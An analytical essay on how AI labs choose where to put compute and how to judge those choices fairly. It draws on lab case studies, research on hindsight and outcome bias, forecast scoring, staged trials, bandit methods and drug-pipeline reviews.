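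The funding round fell through. The founders told shareholders in a letter that they had needed to raise $2 billion within six weeks to secure a large cluster of chips, but missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Kwon (2026) in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*.

Poolside kept building models with the resources it had. *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) describes a small coding model that went from the start of training to release in under nine weeks. In July it scored 70.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line. A DeepSeek model with almost fourteen times as many parameters scored 64.0%, and Kimi K3, the best large open model in the comparison, scored 88.3%. The team was evidently good but still some way from the frontier.

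In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion for a licence to the software it uses to build models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Nvidia is also investing $1 billion in what remains of the company. The founders are staying, and Poolside can still sell the same software to others. It intends to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. They may be very happy with the deal, so it would be wrong to call the company a failure, but its test of "first code, then AGI" ended with Nvidia offering jobs to much of the team.

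Cognition has done much better. In 2024 it launched Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. By May 2026 it had raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion, and its annualised revenue was $492 million, according to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026). In August, The Information ran a headline about both its booming growth and its high spending.

Cognition built its coding model, SWE-2, without training a frontier base model of its own. It started from Kimi K3 and added its own reinforcement learning, which raised the score by four to six points on each of the four benchmarks in the earlier table. SWE-2 comes within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode at 64% less cost, but on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4 it scores about half as high as Fable or Astra. A company can therefore build a good coding business on someone else's model, but the base model still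 limits how well it does on the hardest tasks.

Of the four companies that chose code early, one became a leading lab, one has a thriving business, one licensed its technology to Nvidia and one has yet to release a model widely. The sample is small and leaves out startups that chose code and closed quietly. Including them would probably make the choice look less reliable. Still, these four cases show that choosing code early doesn't by itself make a company a leader.

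### Rival explanations for the successes

Timing is one thing that separates Anthropic from Magic. Mike Krieger told The Verge that he already had the idea for more agentic coding products when he joined Anthropic as chief product officer, but the models weren't good enough. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, told Platformer that he had the same problem with Sonnet 3.5, and that his tiny team built several features with "no idea whether they were going to work". A product that needs a better model can fail one year and succeed the next. A startup with nothing to sell can't wait long for that model, but Anthropic could because it was selling access to the models it had.

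Product design clearly mattered too. Anthropic built Claude Code as a tool for its own staff before selling it, so people who wrote software all day had already tried it. Codex also gained users in 2025 while its benchmark scores stayed flat, which suggests that design contributed a lot to OpenAI's recovery. Design explains less of Anthropic's early growth, because Claude Code brought in only about 10% of the company's $5 billion annualised revenue in September 2025, by Latent Space's figures.

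The quality of the models is a better explanation for that period. Months before Claude Code existed, Cursor switched to Sonnet 3.5 after testing competing models. Avasare also gives Anthropic's research team most of the credit for the company's growth, although he runs growth himself. The reason the models were good is less clear. Celia says Anthropic deliberately strengthened Claude's coding from Claude 3 onwards, but she attributes much of the improvement to solid work on pretraining. Such work would also have helped a lab with a different strategy.

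Avasare says Anthropic was the smallest and least well-funded player, which forced it to choose. That's true compared with OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Anthropic was rich compared with the other companies that had chosen code. In May 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion credit line. Later that year, Poolside failed to raise a smaller sum in time. Anthropic also had Amazon's backing and a large new cluster of Amazon's chips. Having less money than its largest rivals may have led Anthropic to focus, but it still needed a lot of money to act on that focus. Money alone wasn't enough, since OpenAI had more and still fell behind.

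Finally, Anthropic gained from its competitors' mistakes. OpenAI had the first coding model, more compute and the best contest results, but it left work on messy, real codebases largely to Anthropic until the middle of 2025. ChatGPT's success had shifted its focus to consumers. Anthropic couldn't have counted on this when Mann wrote his paper in 2021, or even when it turned away from chatbots in late 2024. If OpenAI had put its team on real codebases a year earlier, Anthropic could have made the same choice and ended up with a much smaller share of the market.

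## Why a known result misleads judgement of the choice behind it

If OpenAI had competed for real codebases sooner, Anthropic's bet on coding would have turned out worse, and people would probably think less of the managers who made it. But the decision would have been just as good, because they would have made it for the same reasons.

People who study decisions have long distinguished the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said its evaluation must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

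### Good choices that fail and poor ones that succeed

Suppose a full-size training run costs 1,000 units of compute and is worth 2,000 if the new idea in it works. Careful managers approve an idea only when small tests at several sizes show a lead that holds up, and their runs work 60% of the time. Careless managers approve whatever the most persuasive researcher is excited about, and their runs work 40% of the time. On average, a careful approval gains the lab 200 units and a careless one loses it 200. If managers of each type approve 100 runs, the expected results are:

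| How the manager chose | Runs that succeed | Runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully | 60 | 40 |
| Carelessly | 40 | 60 |

Two new data mixtures might do equally well in small tests. One keeps the same lead all the way to the full run, while the other runs into trouble only at full size, for a reason no small test could have revealed. Both choices were careful, and given the same evidence, the manager should approve the failed run again.

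If a manager approves an untested change as a favour to a friend and it happens to work, that is a careless success. His boss may well promote him for it, even though he shouldn't make the same choice again. If the change fails, the same choice is a careless failure. Someone who knows only that a run succeeded can't tell whether its manager was careful or lucky, and people who do know how the manager chose still tend to let the result sway their judgement of the choice.

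### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975, in a paper later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that British forces in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the event ended. Each of these groups was given a different one of four possible outcomes, so three of them read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been.

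Students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several classes of students. In every one, the students who were told the outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated the relevance of that sentence at 5.78 on a seven-point scale if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. Knowing the result could easily affect judgements of AI labs in the same way. Programmers' enthusiasm for Claude 3.5 Sonnet now looks like a clear sign that Anthropic should bet on coding. If the bet had failed, people might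 instead have pointed to Anthropic being smaller than its main rivals as a clear sign that it shouldn't have made the bet.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they didn't know it, the estimates still rose by 9.2 points. When he asked others to guess what uninformed students had answered, the estimates rose by 8.7 points. This second task resembles what a company's board does when it asks what the managers should have foreseen.

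People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened. If a lab asks its staff who believed in a successful project from the beginning, more people may therefore say they did than actually did.

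FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures among attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found that the two groups' average answers differed by 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). They also repeated an experiment on how surprising research results seem, which is closer to a lab's work, and found a smaller difference (d = 0.40) among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

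In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled d of only 0.12. The other, by Pinto (2024), added a test for depressive symptoms and describes its main result in almost the same words, so the two studies may share data.

Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes another doubt, raised by Blank and colleagues (2026). They asked 351 researchers at conferences how expected their results seemed afterwards. Many scientists register their predictions before a study, partly to protect themselves from hindsight bias, but the researchers who had done so gave much the same answers as those who hadn't. They concluded that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. However, the answers would also be similar if hindsight bias were strong and registering predictions did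 nothing to reduce it.

The review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still finds the bias in many different settings, and reports that warning people about it has no discernible effect. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot, so the 10.8 points found among Fischhoff's students may not apply to a lab's managers.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew, including the exact odds. Baron and Hershey tested for it in five experiments.

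In the first study, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70.

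Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the gap smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

A student might suspect that the physician knew something more about the patient. To rule this out, another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

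Students' ratings of the man depended even on the result of the option he turned down. When he accepted the certain $200, they rated him 15.1 if the bet would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Similarly, managers who cancel a video model will look wiser if a rival's video model then fails, even if the failure was bad luck.

The last experiment is the most relevant to how labs allocate compute, because it tested whom people would trust with the next decision. The 111 students imagined a partner who chose decks of cards for both of them, and each of them would win $20 if the card drawn was red. In one version, the partner drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards. Switching was a mistake if the first card was red, because that suggested the unknown deck had plenty of red cards, but it was right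 if the first card was black.

The students trusted a partner more when he won than when he lost, even though the losing partner had reasoned better. When the partner won both draws, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let him choose again and one became less willing. When he lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A lab could make the same mistake by giving its next large block of chips to whoever had the last success.

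Outcome bias has held up better than hindsight bias in the one large recent test. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating of the decision was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The study used only one scenario. Every participant also knew the result, so it's unclear whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. The paper also cites a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow, uninformative one.

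Unlike the students in 1988, most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it shouldn't, and even they rated the successful operation higher. Most people may therefore judge a choice by its result more on principle than by mistake.

### When a result is fair evidence

Outside the experiment, that principle is partly right. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the physician knew, but people who judge an AI lab rarely know what its managers had seen. If a lab moves 10,000 chips to an unfamiliar method and the method works, an outsider can reasonably suspect that the managers had promising internal results. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference, and say that when we know only the result, a bad result is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision.

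In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden gives two reasons why it is often rational to raise our estimate of how predictable an event was once we learn that it happened. First, the event is a clue to what evidence people had beforehand. Second, even if we have all of that evidence, we may not be sure what it supported, and the event is a clue to that too.

This could happen with the data mixture from the earlier example, whose lead shrank as the test models grew. A reviewer has all the test scores but can't decide whether to trust the lead or its decline. When she learns that the full-size run failed, she should give the decline more weight. She should also think somewhat less of the manager who ignored it, and doing so isn't a bias.

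Hedden says his defence is partial, since people can still shift their opinions too far. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024) replies that psychologists often already recognise these legitimate inferences and design their studies to account for them. With the roulette wheel, for example, there was no hidden information to infer and no doubt about the odds, yet winning still raised the ratings by almost ten points on average. Hedden's argument is stronger against Fischhoff's experiments, since Fischhoff conceded that an outcome can teach people something about the situation before it.

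Juries face the same difficulty when they decide whether someone who caused an accident was careless. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Sanchirico (2003) complains in *Finding Error* that people who apply hindsight bias research to courts haven't adequately separated the bias from this rational use of outcomes.

### How much one success is worth

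If results are evidence, the practical issue is how strong they are. In the table of 200 runs, 100 succeeded, and careful managers had approved 60 of those. Someone who knows only that a run succeeded should therefore put the chance that its manager was careful at 60%, up from 50% before. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(good choice | success) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

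A single success is weak evidence here because poor choices succeed so often. Suppose instead that a manager is always careful or always careless, and has four successes in four independent runs:

0.6^4 / (0.6^4 + 0.4^4) = 0.84

Four successes raise the chance that the manager is careful to about 84%. The answer depends heavily on how much difference good choices make.

| Success rate of good and poor choices | Chance of a good choice after one success | After four independent successes |
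|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 55% | 69% |
| 60% and 40% | 60% | 84% |
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 99.6% |

If careful managers succeed 60% of the time and careless ones 40%, each failure cancels one success as evidence of care. To be 95% sure that a manager is careful, we would need to see eight more successes than failures. A careful manager averages about one more success than failure in every five runs, so this would take roughly 40 runs. A team that runs small experiments might complete that many in a few weeks, but a chief executive who redirects the whole company once or twice a year would need 20 to 40 years.

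Combining results from several labs helps less in judging a choice than it seems to. Suppose four labs favour coding for the same reasons and all four do well. If their results were independent, the chance that coding was a good choice would rise to 84%. But suppose a single event, such as a boom in demand for coding tools, decides all four results half the time. The chance of four successes is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6^4, or 0.365, if the choice was good, and 0.213 if it was poor. The chance that coding was a good choice therefore rises only to 63%, and the last three successes add hardly any evidence to the first.

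The frontier labs' results aren't independent of each other, because the labs sell to many of the same customers, face the same chip shortage, hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's products. OpenAI focused seriously on real-world code only after programmers had taken to Claude, so its later success is hardly independent evidence of whether betting on code looked good beforehand. Competition also links the labs' results, since one lab may do well mainly because another neglected the same market. One lab's successive choices aren't independent either. Anthropic's income from coding, for example, helps pay for the chips that make its next project more likely to work.

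### What outsiders never see

People tend to overlook failed companies and cancelled projects. Suppose 20 startups work only on coding and another 20 spread their efforts. Three of the coding startups become worth $10 billion each and the other 17 close. Fifteen of the broader startups survive, each worth $2 billion, and five close. Both groups are worth $30 billion in total. A writer who studies only the survivors will find that the average coding startup is worth five times as much as the average broader one, and may recommend focus to everyone.

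This is a form of what Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn from each other, calls the undersampling of failure. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) also reports his point that people describe the same behaviour as visionary in a successful company and reckless in a failed one, even when they know as much about both. Inside a lab, the equivalent of a closed startup is a project that ended after its first small test. Hardly anyone talks about it a year later, unless a competitor makes the same idea work.

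A lab also can't know what its best alternative would have earned, whereas Baron and Hershey could tell their students what the other bet would have paid. In the earlier invented example, managers expected $60 million from a coding project and $45 million from the writing project they gave up. If the coding project brings in $80 million, it has beaten its forecast. But if the extra $20 million came from a general rise in demand for AI, the writing project might have brought in $90 million.

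People usually guess how the alternative would have turned out, and the guess is easily biased. They can imagine a weak alternative if they like the choice or a strong one if they dislike it, and no later result will prove them wrong.

The judgement also depends on when it is made. The lab in the earlier example diverted half its effort for six months to build a coding tool, which made its later work 1.47 times as fast. The catch-up formula gives the lab's position at different times, compared with where it would have been without the diversion.

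| Months after the start | Progress on the lab's other work |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 months behind |
| 9 | 1.6 months behind |
| 12 | 0.2 months behind |
| 18 | 2.6 months ahead |
| 24 | 5.5 months ahead |

Reviewers would judge the diversion a mistake after nine months and a success after 18, though the decision and its consequences are the same. Altman defended the priorities behind GPT-5.2 at a similarly early point, when users could already see that its prose was worse but could not yet see what the coding work would do for later models.

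Anyone who can choose when a decision is judged can also exploit luck. Suppose a decision made no difference, and at each of four quarterly reviews the lab has an independent 50% chance of looking better off for it. The chance that it looks better off at least once is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, so managers can usually wait for a good quarter and cite it as evidence that they chose well.

### Anthropic's test of the next research step

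These problems affect judgements of small research decisions as well as company strategy, and one of Anthropic's measurements has several of them. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude was acquiring research judgement, the skill that coding agents most clearly lack. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment when the researcher took a detour, a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track.

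For each of 129 such moments, Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

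Claude's score of 64% doesn't show that it now chooses research steps better than Anthropic's researchers do, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally skilled, and each picks a good step 70% of the time. If we keep only the moments when the researcher picked a bad one, the model will still pick a good one about 70% of the time, provided that the two don't find the same moments difficult. It would then win at least 70% of the comparisons without being any better. A model that scores 64% could therefore be worse than the researchers.

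Anthropic uses the researchers' choices as a baseline for comparing models over time, and says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. It also ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the models' suggestions were judged better than the researcher's only about 20% of the time.

The two sets together give a rough estimate of how a model would do in ordinary work. If a tenth of a researcher's steps were detours and the rest were strong, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong steps would win about 24% overall. To reach 50%, more than two thirds of the steps would have to be detours. The estimate is rough because many real steps are neither detours nor strong, and because the 20% describes the models as a group, not Mythos Preview alone.

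Letting the judge see how the session ended causes a different problem. The judge knows that the researcher's detour went badly, but it sees no failures from the model's suggestion because nobody tried it. The judge may also prefer whichever suggestion looks more like the eventual solution. It would then rate a lucky guess above a step that was sensible at the time but would have failed in that session. If Claude has outcome bias, as people do, the models' score on the detours is too high.

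Anthropic used the 127 strong moments to check the judge for bias, and they show that it doesn't simply favour answers from other copies of Claude. They can't rule out outcome bias, though. In those sessions the judge could see that the researcher's step had worked, so the same bias would now favour the researcher and lower the models' score. A judge influenced by outcomes would score the models high on the detours and low on the strong moments, which is the pattern Anthropic found. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the judge and how much from the quality of the steps.

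Anthropic also drew a "practical ceiling" on its chart, the score of an ideal answer written by a model that had seen the whole session. No researcher or model could count on reaching that score in real work, because the answer uses information that nobody had at the time.

The improvement from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments. It is about 17 more wins out of 129, which is probably more than luck. Anthropic seems justified in calling it an early signal that AI systems are getting better at the judgement calls research depends on.

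However, the choice of sessions may exaggerate the improvement. The researchers took the detour even though they were already working with Claude, probably often with Opus 4.5 or a close successor. In some cases that model may have suggested the detour or gone along with it. If so, it would tend to repeat the mistake when asked again from the same point, while a newer model that had played no part in the session would not have that disadvantage.

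## Methods for judging an allocation choice more fairly

Anthropic had to reconstruct its researchers' choices from old sessions, and the judge could see how each session had ended. A lab can avoid much of both problems by writing down what it expects from a choice before anyone knows the result.

### Records made before the result

Take the earlier example of a lab with 10,000 spare chips for a month and three projects that each need all of them. Its managers could record their decision on a single page:

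- Options: a coding project, a writing project and a video project.
- Forecasts: coding will be worth $60 million, writing $45 million and video $30 million, each with a range.
- Reasons: customers want agents that can work for longer, and the coding project did well in small tests.
- Evidence that would change the decision: after a week, the new agent completes fewer than half of the test tasks.

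The forecast for writing matters as much as the one for coding, because it stops people from later inventing an alternative that suits their opinion of the choice. The last item makes it harder for managers to explain away bad news once their reputations depend on the project.

A record also lets reviewers judge the decision without knowing how it turned out. Asking people to ignore a result does little to reduce hindsight bias, so a lab would do better to choose reviewers who haven't heard it. This could work for a decision about an obscure data mixture, but hardly for one about Sora, because reviewers would probably already know the result.

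The drug company GSK already keeps part of such a record. Its managers expect an estimate of a drug's "probability of pharmacological success" at every early-stage review. This is roughly the chance that the drug will have the intended effect in most patients without undue risk. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success* argues that this practice makes decisions more transparent, but leaves open how well the estimates predict what happens, which a company can learn only by scoring them against the results.

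### Scoring the forecasts

The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a manager wants to move half of a lab's effort into coding for six months, and he and a more sceptical colleague each write down their forecasts.

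| Forecast for the end of the six months | Happened? | Manager | Score | Colleague | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents complete at least 60% of test tasks | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 70% | 0.09 |
| A typical research project takes a third less time | No | 60% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Readers like the new model's prose as much as the old one's | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| The writing team loses at most one researcher | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
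| Average | | | 0.23 | | 0.11 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the manager did only slightly better than that. He was right about the coding agents, the result the lab would probably mention first in public, but he misjudged how much the agents would help research and how much the diversion would hurt writing. The case for the diversion depended on both.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the manager believes something has a 70% chance and says so, he can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 90%, his expected score worsens to 0.25, and if he claims to be certain, to 0.30.

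Four forecasts are far too few to show that the colleague is better. We would need about 30 independent forecasts to distinguish someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time, averaging 0.16, from someone who always says 50%. We would need nearly 400 if the forecaster says 60% and is right 60% of the time, which averages 0.24.

A chief executive won't make 400 large decisions, but OpenAI's research leaders already rank about 300 projects every month or two. If they estimated the probability of a checkable result for each project they fund, they could learn within a year or so how good their forecasts are. Many of the projects share code and succeed or fail together, so this would take somewhat longer than if the projects were independent.

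A manager can accurately predict that a coding project will succeed and still be wrong to fund it, because a writing project would have been more valuable. If the lab never ran the writing project, nobody can score the forecast for it.

### Trials at increasing scale

A lab can get some of the missing evidence by running a small version of each option before it commits. Suppose the managers in the first example expect coding to beat writing by $15 million because they see a 70% chance that coding is better by $30 million and a 30% chance that writing is better by $20 million. They could give each project 5% of the chips for a month, for about $1.4 million in total, and then choose whichever does better.

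If the trial picks the better project with probability a, following it instead of simply choosing coding gains, in millions of dollars,

0.3 × a × 20 − 0.7 × (1 − a) × 30 = 27a − 21

A trial that is right 80% of the time gains only $0.6 million, which is less than it costs. At 90% it gains $3.3 million, and it breaks even at about 83%. Small trials are worth running when they are fairly accurate or very cheap, and when managers are unsure which option is better. A lab can start with 1% of the chips, drop any option that is clearly failing and run larger trials of the rest. Later reviewers will then have a real result for the option the lab turned down.

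Small trials can mislead when an effect appears only at large scale, as with the data mixture whose lead disappeared in the full run. Trials of new ways of working can mislead in the same way. If one team tries a new coding agent, its colleagues can easily review the extra code, but once every team uses the agent, reviewers may not keep up, and each team would then gain less than the trial suggested.

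Long delays are harder to deal with, because running a trial on fewer chips doesn't make its consequences arrive sooner. In the earlier example, the lab that diverted half its effort to coding was still behind after nine months, so if it had relied on a nine-month trial, it would have rejected a choice that turned out well. A trial that short also wouldn't show the harm of losing a writing team that the lab needs two years later.

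A fair trial also needs comparable teams. If managers give the new agent to their most enthusiastic teams, they can't separate its effect from that of enthusiasm. Choosing the teams at random, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, solves this, but teams in the same company share code and ideas. If the other teams copy what the agent helped to build, they speed up too, and the agent looks less useful than it is.

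Labs could also test their rankings by funding some lower-ranked projects at random. Suppose a lab funds its top 100 projects and five picked at random from those ranked 101 to 150. If projects from just below the cutoff regularly do as well as those from just above it, the ranking isn't helping much near the cutoff. The lab gives up little, because the five displace the projects its managers valued least.

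### Allocation by trial and adjustment

A lab could also keep adjusting its allocation as results come in. Mathematicians study this as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. He has to try each machine often enough to learn what it pays, but he can't put the coins he spends on poor machines into the best one.

Regret is the return from the best fixed choice minus the return the lab actually got. Suppose a month of coding always earns 6 units, a month of writing 5 and a month of video 3. A lab that doesn't know this tries each for two months, then sticks with coding for the other six months of the year. It earns 64 units. Coding all year would have earned 72, so the lab's regret is 8.

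One standard method gives each option a bonus for uncertainty and then picks the highest total:

average return so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the player has tried that option, and returns lie between 0 and 1. After 20 rounds, an option that averaged 0.6 over 15 tries has a total of 1.23, while one that averaged 0.5 over five tries has 1.59, so the player chooses the second option next. As the tries add up, the bonuses shrink and the player chooses the best option in nearly every round, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

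The bandit method works only if the return on each option doesn't depend on earlier choices, and according to the acceleration argument, it does. Suppose a month of coding directly produces only 2 units and a month of other work produces 5, but every month of coding permanently adds 1 unit to what each later month of other work produces. A lab using the bandit method would try both, see that coding produces less, and mostly abandon it. But the best plan for the year is to spend either the first four or the first five months on coding and the rest on other work.

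| Plan for 12 months | Return | Standard regret | Shortfall from the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work throughout | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Four months of coding, then other work | 80 | 18 | 0 |

The standard measure of regret ranks the worse plan above the better one. It compares what a lab earned with what it would have earned by doing other work every month while keeping the history it actually had. It therefore compares the lab that began with coding to an imaginary lab that did no coding, still got the benefits of coding, and earned 98.

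*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) points out that a player can achieve low regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". It proposes a different measure, policy regret, which compares the player's result with what would actually have happened under another plan. By this measure, the lab that began with coding did 20 units better than it would have by doing other work all year.

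Policy regret is the right measure for judging a lab, but it is hard to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee low policy regret if the effects of a choice can last forever. In their proof, the first move decides all later losses, so the player learns of a mistake only when it is too late to correct. If effects last only a limited number of rounds, the player can hold each choice for longer than that and judge it by its average loss over the period.

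For a frontier lab, those periods would have to be long. OpenAI needed half a year to rebuild its strength in pretraining, so a lab might have to keep each allocation for a year to see its effects properly. It would get five observations in five years, while the models, the market and its competitors all changed.

The problem can be hard even when the returns are known in advance. In *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) study options joined in a network, where choosing one also changes the later returns on its neighbours. They show that finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. The best plan may not be to stick with one option or to always choose the one with the highest current return.

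The problem is easier when options form separate groups and every option in a group raises the returns on all the others in it. The best plan is then to choose one group and stay in it, taking the option with the highest return each time. This resembles Brockman's case for picking areas that reinforce each other and cutting the separate branch that included Sora. In the model, though, any two options in a group help each other equally, while coding probably helps writing more than writing helps coding. The rule is also meant for returns that only rise, but a lab's writing can get worse while its staff work on something else.

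### Tests of research judgement

Small research choices are easier to judge, because researchers can run the experiments and see who chose well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 24 experts and 20 models on eight AI research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. At least two experts tried each problem.

Neither the experts nor the models wrote any code. They described each experiment to a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which ran it on a single H100 and reported the result. They then chose the next experiment, and continued until they had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

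Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied a lot between problems. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

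The models' compute efficiency in reaching a good answer has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months. None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, though neither did any of the experts' submissions.

The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 was less careful about luck and rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A lab that lets such a model choose its experiments could build on improvements that were only due to chance.

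In one variation directly relevant to decision records, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. The model often began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. The model also read more widely, which may have helped more than the predictions did.

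In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether the better of two ideas can be picked without running an experiment. The task was to predict which of two competing methods from conference papers had won on more benchmarks. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 older pairs and could search earlier papers was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without the training, it did about as well as guessing.

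Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs of ideas about language models to 25 experts, with five experts judging each pair. The majority judgment was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained model was right on 64.4%. The difference is only seven pairs, so luck may explain part of it. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, the model was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

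The experts' agreement with each other is more worrying for labs, because individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time even though the majority did no better than chance. A committee may therefore agree on which project to fund only because its members share the same mistaken intuitions. For the same reason, I'd be careful with tests such as Anthropic's TASTE, which scores models on whether they prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced researchers.

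These tests are still far from being able to guide how a lab divides its budget. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal measures only tactical taste, because everyone starts with a fixed problem. Wen and colleagues likewise compare two ideas for the same goal on the same benchmarks, but a lab deciding between code and video has no benchmark that covers both.

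TasteVal's problems also come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had still been able to see the score. But a lab's managers almost never have a clear score, and their choices also affect who stays.

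Predictions like Wen and colleagues' could still help managers in the early rounds, when a lab has hundreds of ideas and little evidence about any of them, but nobody seems to have shown this yet. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can predict such results at least as well as frontier models, but it doesn't test whether using them to shortlist ideas leads to better research.

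### AstraZeneca's review of its drug projects

Drug companies have more experience than AI labs in judging whole research portfolios. They also test drugs in stages of increasing scale. Phase I trials mainly check whether a drug is safe, phase II whether it seems to work, and phase III whether it works in a large group of patients.

AstraZeneca reviewed its small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010, a total of 142. BioPharma Dive gives the share that passed each phase.

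| Phase | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| I | 59% | 48% |
| II | 15% | 29% |
| III | 60% | 67% |

AstraZeneca's high pass rate in phase I was a bad sign, because the company was letting through drugs that failed later at greater expense. Krol (2014), in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*, explains that managers had judged teams by how many compounds were in active testing, which gave the teams a reason to push weak ones forward. One project had seven back-up molecules, all of which failed because of the same toxic effect. An AI lab that rewards teams for the number of experiments they run could expect similar behaviour.

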